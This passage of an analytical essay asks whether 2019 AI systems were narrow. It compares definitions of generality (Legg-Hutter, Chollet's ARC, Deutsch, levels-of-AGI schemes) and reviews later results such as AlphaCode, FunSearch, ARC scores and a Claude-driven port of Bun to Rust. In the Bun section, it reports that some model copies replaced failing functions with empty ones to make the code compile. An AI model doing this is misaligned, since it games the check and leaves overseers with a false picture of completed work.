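Even if premise (4) is true and no system of 2019 could write a new program, the conclusion (6), that these systems were narrow and that more of the same method would not make them general, also requires premise (5), that a general intelligence can write new programs. How well the premises support the conclusion depends on what "narrow" and "general" mean, and writers of the time used these words in several ways.

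### Minds and range

Popular writers often use "strong AI" to mean AGI and "weak AI" to mean narrow AI. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms in 1980, used them for two claims about computers and minds, neither of which concerns how many tasks a machine can do. Strong AI was the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind, and weak AI was the claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds.

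Searle's Chinese room argument shows the difference between being general and having a mind. In Reese's version for Porchlight Books, a librarian who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room full of rule books. Someone slides a question in Chinese under the door, and the librarian uses the books to look up the symbols and copy out a brilliant answer without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. But a room that can answer any question in Chinese has an enormous range, so it could be general without having a mind, whereas a mouse may well have a mind despite its small range.

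Reese conflated the two ideas. He defined an AGI by its versatility, then wrote that the whole question of AGI depends on understanding. A later survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), calls AGI "fundamentally different from Strong AI". Premise (5) is about what a system can do, so only the system's range is relevant.

### Breadth of tasks

The simplest way to distinguish narrow systems from general ones is to count tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes Ben Goertzel's definition of intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Goertzel also co-edited the 2007 book that helped to spread the term AGI, in which he and Cassio Pennachin expected an AGI to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

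There is no agreed way to count tasks. GPT-2 could continue a news story, a recipe or a poem. Continuing such texts could count as hundreds of tasks or as one, predicting the next token.

### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a list of tasks by including every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game with a score. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

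Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, scaled so the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, much as it halves a program's weight in Solomonoff's method.

One of their environments rewards the agent whenever its action differs from the one before. If describing this game takes 20 bits and describing chess takes 500, perfect chess adds at most 2^(−500) to an agent's score, while alternating between two actions adds up to 2^(−20), or about one in a million. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can only play chess. Legg and Hutter concluded that its score would be very low, below that of a simple program that keeps a table of which actions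 have brought rewards. They added that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

Nobody can compute K exactly, so nobody can compute the score exactly. Legg and Hutter also left open how well a person would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, to justify the weights. This is a serious objection because the weights largely determine the score. In the example, chess counts for almost nothing only because its rules take longer to describe, and the tasks people care about rarely have the shortest descriptions.

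### Efficiency at learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task shows little about a machine's intelligence, because its developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. But within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

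He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Roughly, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. Generalization difficulty reflects how far the test situations differ from what the system was ready for. If two systems with negligible priors reach the same skill at the same game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after 10,000, the first is a thousand times as efficient.

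Chollet also considered what a system's developers knew when judging whether it generalizes. By his standard, a sorting algorithm proved correct does not generalize, because its developers provided for every situation it faces. In 2017 he had contrasted the local generalization of deep learning with the extreme generalization of people. He now placed broad generalization, across a whole category of related tasks, between the two.

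But he did not think people were general in an absolute sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest route. He concluded that tests of AI should use human tasks, and rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single scale for all possible minds.

To test his definition, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle has about three examples, each with a coloured input grid and a coloured output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, getting every cell right within three attempts. In one puzzle, a diagonal line must continue until it hits a red obstacle and then rebound. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often.

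The puzzles involve no language or school knowledge. They assume only what some psychologists think people are born with, such as the expectation that objects persist, a sense of small numbers and some basic geometry. Chollet released 400 puzzles for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept another 200 private so that developers could not write solutions to them in advance. Every puzzle was solvable by at least one of three people with high IQs. As far as he knew, no existing machine learning technique could make real progress on them.

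Chollet comes close to premise (5) with ARC, because its examples are a specification and he expected a successful solver to search for a program that met it. In his scheme, the intelligent part of a system generates programs for new tasks, and a program is only its product. He took intelligence to be the writing of new programs, in this broad sense.

Chollet admitted that he had not measured how difficult the puzzles were, that success on them might predict nothing outside the test, and that they might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. That seems right, though Chollet had offered his definition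 as useful and had not claimed it was the only valid one.

### Explanations and aims

Deutsch reserved "thinking" for processes that create explanations, and held that an AGI must also choose its own aims. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, pick the most interesting move instead of the best one, or invent another game. A chess engine cannot do any of these last three things, because narrowing its search made it strong but also removed those options. Deutsch inferred that engineers who improve AI in this way are not moving toward AGI.

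He also thought nobody could write a test for an AGI, since an AGI has no fixed criterion of correct output. He agreed with Turing that people would know one when they saw it, which makes his definition hard to apply to doubtful cases.

In a later conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, published by Walker as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gave a better argument for leaving a machine's ideas unrestricted. He said that nobody in 1900 would have expected a way to generate unlimited electricity to involve uranium atoms, and that a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker replied that this was a reason to leave a machine's knowledge unrestricted, but not its goals. Deutsch answered that a creative system has to choose between options such as steam and solar power, and needs values that it can change.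 But Pinker's argument is stronger, because steam and solar power are means, and a machine could keep switching between them while its goal of generating electricity stayed fixed.

### Many narrow services

Pinker also doubted that anyone needed a single system for everything, because specialised tools are more efficient. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly imagined a growing collection of AI services in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Each service would be built for a limited task, such as translation or circuit design. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover any task people wanted done.

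Drexler treats writing new programs as a narrow job. In his account, no single service is general, but the whole collection has the breadth of an AGI. Deutsch would deny that the collection is an AGI, since people would still choose its aims. But he suggested to Pinker that a general system might turn out cheaper, as happened with washing machines, whose makers replaced purpose-built circuits with universal chips.

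### Later definitions with degrees

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do. A narrow system does a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and a general one does a "wide range of non-physical tasks", according to a copy of the paper's table on Zbigatron, a personal blog. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), general systems must also be able to learn new skills, but Morris and colleagues did not require consciousness.

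Performance has six levels. Level 0 is software that is not AI, such as a compiler, and a level 1, or "Emerging", system performs about as well as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" in its version of the table. The chatbots of 2023 were "Emerging AGI".

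In this scheme, performance comes in degrees, but a system is either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposed five levels of generality.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues compared machines with a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each a weight of 10%. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the weights are equal, a system could score 90% without being able to remember anything new from one day to the next.

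### Four cases

The table applies these definitions to Deep Blue, DeepCoder (whose network guides a search for short list-processing programs), GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, and a human programmer. The people who proposed the definitions gave some of the verdicts on chess programs, and all the other verdicts are estimates.

| Definition of generality | Deep Blue | DeepCoder | GPT-2 | Human programmer |
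|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | Narrow | Narrow | Depends how one counts | General |
| Reward in all computable environments | Very low | Very low | Probably low | Unknown |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks | Almost none | Some, but only for list tasks | Low, after vast experience | General, within human tasks |
| Explanations and own aims | Not general | Not general | Not general | General |
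| Levels of performance and breadth | Virtuoso, narrow | Narrow | Emerging at best | General, level unclear |
| Match with an educated adult | Near 0% | Near 0% | Probably well below 27% | Near 100% |

DeepCoder is the only system in the table built to write programs, and it is narrow under every definition. By Chollet's standard, though, it has one advantage over GPT-2, because it can work out a new list task from a few examples.

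Neither "narrow" nor "general" describes GPT-2 well, because it could attempt almost anything that people do in writing but did most of it badly. Chollet called general intelligence a spectrum, and if he is right, a system can fall short of general without being narrow.

The verdicts on the human programmer also differ. To reach "Competent" across most tasks, she would have to match the median translator at translation and the median lawyer at law, which hardly anyone could do. Hendrycks, Song and their co-authors avoided this problem by comparing machines with one educated person rather than with the combined skills of all educated people.

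### Must a general intelligence be able to program?

Read literally, premise (5) is false of most people. Fewer than one person in a hundred works as a programmer, and most of the others could not write a sorting program, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

The premise can also fail for machines under some of the definitions. Morris and colleagues required competence at most tasks, and programming could be among the exceptions. Hendrycks, Song and their co-authors deliberately left out specialised know-how. In 2022 Gary Marcus, who later co-wrote their paper, proposed five tests for AGI and required success in any three, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). One was to write over 10,000 lines of working code from an English description, so a system could have passed without programming.

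A more plausible premise is that a general intelligence can learn to write new programs, as people can with a textbook and some months of practice. But the argument then needs a different version of (4), that the systems of 2019 could not learn to write new programs. GPT-2 could, since it solved a few of the APPS problems after further training on 30 GB of Python.

It learned extremely inefficiently, though. Someone reading 1,000 characters a minute for eight hours a day would need about 170 years to get through 30 GB of code. The comparison is a little unfair, because a student comes to the textbook with a lifetime of other experience, but GPT-2 had also read 40 GB of ordinary text. By Chollet's definition, this inefficiency is a much better reason than (4) for denying that GPT-2 was general, and it would hold even if every program the model wrote afterwards was new.

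### Would a system that writes programs be general?

A system that can write some Python programs is not necessarily general. Python can express any computation, so for any task a computer could do, some Python program does it, but the system may not be able to write that program.

A universal language contains at least one program for every specification that a computer could meet, but a system that writes in that language may still be unable to choose the right one. The system's ability is the probability that it writes a program that meets the specification it is given, and this can be close to zero for nearly every specification. For example, a few lines of code can print every possible string of characters in order of length. Given unlimited time, they would print every program that anyone will ever write, but they would not help someone who wanted a particular one.

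The BF experiments are a practical example, since the system wrote in a universal language and still found no successful program for about a third of its tasks. Deutsch made the same point to Pinker when he said that a universal computer can run a program for speaking any language but does not come with that program, and that the hard part is creating the knowledge to write it.

Success at programming would be strong evidence of breadth if it covered every kind of specification, because a system that could write a working program for any request could write a translator or a chess engine and then run it. The systems of 2019 were far from being able to do this. For example, RobustFill's spreadsheet tasks were all of one kind.

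The history of chess is a reason for caution about the cases in between. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess players use, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue later won without most of them, though many researchers had assumed that a machine would need them too. Chollet argued that a person must use general abilities to learn to play chess well, while a machine can take a shortcut. He concluded that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. By that standard, writing programs for many kinds of unfamiliar specifications may show intelligence, but solving contest problems after training on thousands of similar ones does not.

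### From narrow now to narrow always

Even if every system of 2019 was narrow, the second half of (6) would need a further argument, because a narrow system does not prove that its training method can produce only narrow systems. Narrowness is a property of a trained system, and the same method can produce very different systems. Engineers can train one network design on chess games to get a chess player, or on web pages to get a language model. In Chollet's terms, the training procedure is the candidate for intelligence and the trained network is its product.

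Deutsch's history of chess programs doesn't prove that future advances in AI will come from narrowing either. That conclusion would be an induction from past cases, which a follower of Popper cannot accept. Deutsch's real reason is that a program trained to meet a fixed objective cannot choose its own, however large it is. But such a program could still perform most human tasks, or learn new ones quickly, and would then count as general under most of the other definitions.

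By November 2019 Chollet was more cautious than in his 2017 blog post. He now allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalise more strongly than existing models did. He insisted only that winning games could not show this, and that researchers would have to measure how much prior knowledge and training a system needed to master tasks its developers had not foreseen.

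## Whether the limits lay in the method or in its scale

If the limits of 2019 came from the method, larger networks and more data should have changed them little. Chollet predicted this in 2017, when he wrote that programming would stay out of reach for deep learning however much data engineers supplied. Deutsch had said something similar about AGI in 2012. In a comparison that Velthoven and Marcus quote, he likened people who hope to build an AGI before they know what makes one work to people who think a tall enough skyscraper will fly. A system that wrote good programs from descriptions would refute Chollet's prediction, but Deutsch could still deny that it was an AGI.

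### What changed after 2019

Engineers did build far larger networks and train them on far more code, the changes Chollet thought would not help. They also began to train and use the networks in new ways, and a critic can argue that some of these replaced the method instead of scaling it up.

One such change is reinforcement learning on checked answers. A model writes several programs for the same problem, a computer tests them, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so nobody has to supply a correct program. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and two programs out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25. In one common version, training then raises the probability of each successful program in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and lowers the probability of each failure in proportion to 0.25. Abolafia and colleagues had already trained a small network on its own best attempts in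 2018, but a large language model starts out writing plausible code, so it succeeds often enough to learn from much harder problems.

Models also began to reason at length. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out its working before it answers. A network does roughly the same amount of calculation per token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working does about a thousand times as much as one that writes ten. This largely removes the limit of a fixed number of steps. Many systems now also run the programs they write, read the error messages and try again.

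| Change | Is it still the method the critics meant? |
|---|---|
| Larger networks | Yes |
| More code in the training set | Yes |
| Many attempts, filtered by tests | Partly, since ordinary software picks the winners |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Partly, since the model learns from its own attempts |
| Longer reasoning | Disputed, since the network is of the same kind but works through many more steps |
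| Running and repairing code | No, if the method means a network working alone |

Chollet had recommended combining networks with search and ordinary code, so he could fairly count success in the last rows as support for his view, but not success in the first two. The best test of his prediction is therefore a system that improved mainly through greater size and more data.

### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode comes fairly close, because it appeared in February 2022, before models reasoned at length or repaired their own programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on 715 GB of code from GitHub and then on competition problems with human solutions. For each new problem, the model writes many programs. The system discards those that fail the examples in the problem statement, groups the rest and submits at most ten.

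AlphaCode's training data were all older than its test problems. The team also generated extra tests, because in earlier collections of competition problems 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. The extra tests cut this to 4%. The best version of AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the held-out problems.

In ten simulated Codeforces contests, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. But its estimated rating put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggested that stronger contestants enter more often, which would make the field in any one contest better than users as a whole.

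One problem gives two strings, s and t, and asks whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing backspace in place of some letters. Each backspace loses two letters, the one not typed and the one before it, unless nothing is left to delete. AlphaCode's program compares the strings from the end. If the last letters match, it crosses both off, and if they differ, it drops two letters from s. With "ababa" and "ba", the last two letters match and nothing remains of t, so the answer is yes. With "ababa" and "bb", the program uses up s without matching any letters, so the answer is no. The problem statement does not include the ideas of working backwards or dropping letters in pairs, whereas SPoC's pseudocode had given its network every step.

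Li and colleagues also checked for copying. They took 50 correct C++ programs and 50 correct Python programs by the model, found the longest passage that each shared with the training data, and did the same for programs by people. The model's longest shared passages were slightly longer on average, but about 3% of the human programs shared more than 600 characters with the competition data, compared with less than 1% of the model's. Most shared passages only read the input. The team also split up 50 of the model's programs by hand to see where each piece came from, and found no copied central logic.

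A search for shared text would miss a copied solution with new variable names, but a second experiment helps detect such copying. The team reworded some problems and tested the programs that a smaller AlphaCode model wrote in response. With the original wording, 17.1% of the programs were correct. The figure was 19.4% with a wordier version and 0.1% when the team turned the problem into its opposite. If the model had been reproducing memorised answers to familiar problems, it would have kept giving the same answers.

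Larger models did better, but the gains were uneven. The table shows how many problems of each of four kinds the models solved when allowed 10,000 programs and ten submissions per problem. A greedy algorithm takes the option that looks best at each step, and dynamic programming builds an answer from stored answers to smaller problems.

| Parameters | Greedy | Mathematics | Graphs | Dynamic programming |
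|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 13.1% | 19.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 1 billion | 19.7% | 22.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| 9 billion | 23.7% | 29.4% | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| 41 billion | 25.0% | 28.2% | 13.6% | 8.8% |

Enlarging the model from 300 million to 9 billion parameters improved its scores on every kind of problem. Enlarging it further to 41 billion made little difference, and two of the scores fell, perhaps by chance.

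Training seems to have mattered at least as much as scale. On APPS, GPT-2 solved no competition problems with five attempts at each. An AlphaCode model with one billion parameters, smaller than the largest GPT-2, solved 7.1% of them with five unfiltered attempts. Codex, with 12 billion parameters but no further training on APPS, solved 0.09%.

These figures need some caution because the GitHub code dated from July 2021, when public projects already contained solutions to APPS problems, and the APPS tests were weak. Oddly, the model also did better on competition problems than on the easier interview problems (5.2%). But if 60% of its successes were false, its success rate would still be 2.8%, compared with zero for GPT-2. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) notes that only DeepMind had evaluated AlphaCode at that point, so all of this rests on the company's own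 tests.

Even so, AlphaCode is hard to reconcile with Chollet's prediction. A network trained on examples could turn long English descriptions into whole programs in ordinary languages, even without a filter. A 30-line contest program is still very far from a codebase.

### New constructions from search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, combine a language model with an evolutionary search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, whose best-known result concerns cap sets.

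A cap set is a set of points, no three of which form a line. Each point has n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points, far too many to try every set, and the largest cap set mathematicians had found had 496 points.

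The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one to a set unless it would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. The search began with a trivial function, scored each new one by the size of the set it produced, and asked the model to improve on some of the best. It eventually found a function that produces a set of 512 points.

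AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, can alter much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49.

Neither result could have been in the training data, because nobody had published a cap set of that size or a 48-step method of that kind. These systems wrote new programs in the strongest of the three senses, that of a new algorithm. Premise (4), that learning systems cannot do so, is therefore false for a language model used inside a search procedure.

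FunSearch does not show that scaling up the method of 2019 would have been enough. Its search kept the good ideas and discarded the bad ones, and people supplied an automatic score for each problem. But genetic programming had used scores and selection since the 1990s, with random changes in place of a model's suggestions. FunSearch added a source of suggestions that had learned from existing code, which is what Larson had said machines lacked.

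### Half a million lines in another language

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project on a much larger scale. Bun is a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to decide when to free memory, and mistakes in those decisions had caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source.

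He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. As many as 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others saw only the result and looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. None of the code worked at first. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies fixed in batches. They then worked through failures in Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, until every test passed on six platforms.

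The repairs were essential. A translator would have to average no more than about one mistake per 770,000 lines to have an even chance of getting 535,496 lines right in a single pass. In 2019 the SPoC network got about one line in seven wrong.

Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He also lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the Zig program also added a file to a list. Rust leaves its version of the check out of the finished product, so the step that added the file was lost too.

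Willison (2026), a programmer who was not involved, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That supports Sumner's claim that the new Bun is in everyday use.

The port's text is new, but it does almost exactly what the old program did and uses the same algorithms, so it belongs with the translated binary search among the hard cases. Its length would have astonished most people who followed the field in 2019. But the specification was a complete working program with a huge set of tests, whereas Chollet had asked for a codebase from a product description. Sumner, an expert, was also watching for trouble. When he asked for code that would compile, some copies of the model replaced the functions that failed with empty ones, and he had to change the instructions.

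### Open problems and ARC

An unsolved problem is a good test of novelty because its solution cannot be in the training set. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 68 that were still open, with a fixed budget for each, and the model solved two. Solving them takes new ideas, though mostly for proofs rather than programs.

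Even here, a tester has to check that a solution is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions already in print. If Astra's two solutions are new, a model can do original work on such problems, though at this budget it rarely does.

Chollet's ARC puzzles give the longest record. The first version is now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize, a foundation he helped start, runs the tests. In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, the player must work out an unfamiliar game's rules and aim by playing it.

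| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the first public contest | About 20% |
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Early version of o3 | 75.7% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
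| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The hidden puzzles were not the same every year, so small differences between years' scores mean little. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations and used no neural network.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026), the Standard harness works the same way for every company's model, and its score is the one to use in comparisons. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to manage what the model keeps in view. Both results date from the same day, so the 37-point gap between them shows how much the software around a network can add, not progress over time.

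The earlier rows are the best evidence that Chollet was partly right. Four years of larger models and more data raised the score from 0% to 5%. Within another year it reached 75.7% with o3, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, which accounts for part of the gain but probably not most of it. For ARC, the limit seems to have been in how engineers trained and used the networks, whereas the ability to write short programs had grown with size and data well before o3.

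### Evidence on the other side

High scores on programming tests still need checking for contamination. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known of these tests, consists of 500 real bugs in Python projects on GitHub. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

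The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination had therefore raised some scores and bad tests had lowered others, and nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other. A critic may fairly disregard the scores, but the audit doesn't affect AlphaCode's results on held-out problems, which were newer than its training data, or the cap set result.

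Research is a harder test than repairing code, because nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another company's model had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of a machine's work on their own question. Still, Deutsch would expect these results from a system that can carry out a task but cannot judge which answer is worth having.

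### What the critics say now

Chollet has revised his claim the most. In an ARC Prize post about o3 in December 2024, he wrote that a system facing a new task has to recombine what it knows into a new program, and that OpenAI's reasoning models could now do this, although language models had long been unable to. He also argued that a bigger GPT-4 would never have gained this ability, because the advance came from a new idea. He therefore dropped his claim that such systems cannot create new programs, but still held that scale alone is not enough. He did not consider o3 an AGI, since it failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He proposed a new criterion, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines.

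Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning needed to be combined with other techniques. In a 2025 essay he said that o3 and similar models had proved him right, because they do better when they can write and run ordinary code. That is a reasonable reading of the Bun port, which depended on a compiler and a set of tests, but less so of AlphaCode's unfiltered attempts, which a network wrote alone. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. The Bun port would not pass the programming test he proposed in 2022, because that test called for code written from a description in English.

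Marks has not changed his view. In his 2022 book *Non-Computable You*, he again argued that no computer can be creative. No result is likely to change his mind. AlphaEvolve would fail his test whatever algorithms it found, because its makers built it to find algorithms.

Deutsch told the investor Naval, in *The Deutsch Files I*, that he used ChatGPT many times a day and had expected to wait decades for a chatbot that good. So he had underestimated what the method could do, but he said that his view of AGI was "unchanged". He described asking for a picture of Socrates and his friends, with the young Plato built like a wrestler. The system drew Plato without a shirt, and further instructions failed to correct this. Deutsch thought that even the worst human artist would have understood the request.

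He also argued to Naval against the view that new ideas can be found by searching. The text of *On the Origin of Species* is among all possible books of its length, but Darwin did not find it by looking through them, and nobody could. This repeats the efficiency objection, which FunSearch partly answers because its model skipped nearly all the useless candidates. Deutsch would probably say that the priority function was a small step inside a framework that people had built, whereas Darwin gave old words such as "selection" a new meaning.

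By September 2025 Deutsch thought he wrote perhaps twice as fast with language models. In Sana's podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he said the models were going in a great direction, but one "almost the opposite" of the direction towards AGI. He distinguished work with a fixed aim, such as adding 357 to 753, from the work of a gardener, who is still guessing what the garden should be while digging it. Translating Bun had a fixed aim. When the host asked what would be a sign of AGI, Deutsch said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not anything in a machine.

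Deutsch has, however, accepted one possible sign of general intelligence in a machine. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a future model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so would be AGI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes his answer, "I think it would, yes". In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, the model's story includes why it chose that problem, and Deutsch says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. A model that solved quantum gravity because a user told it to might therefore not satisfy him. He had made a similar point to Pinker in the 2023 dialogue that Walker hosted, saying that a creative system cannot also be obedient.

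Some people who build these systems share part of his doubt. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, reports that the head of Google DeepMind has his own "Einstein test", which is whether a model given only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity. Albergotti writes that today's models would "probably not" pass, and that they lack an algorithmic piece that may require an understanding of the physical world. If such a piece is missing, scaling up current methods will not be enough to supply it.

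Deutsch gave Naval a more definite way to prove him wrong. If language models prove the Riemann conjecture, he said, "then I'm wrong", and he did not expect them to prove "anything like it". The conjecture says that a certain function equals zero only at points on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that they include a new result about where that function cannot be zero, and a proof of one case of the similarly famous Hodge conjecture. Neither is a proof of the Riemann conjecture, and OpenAI warned that the results it had not put into a form a computer can check could contain errors. If the results hold up, whether they prove Deutsch wrong depends on what he meant by "anything like it".
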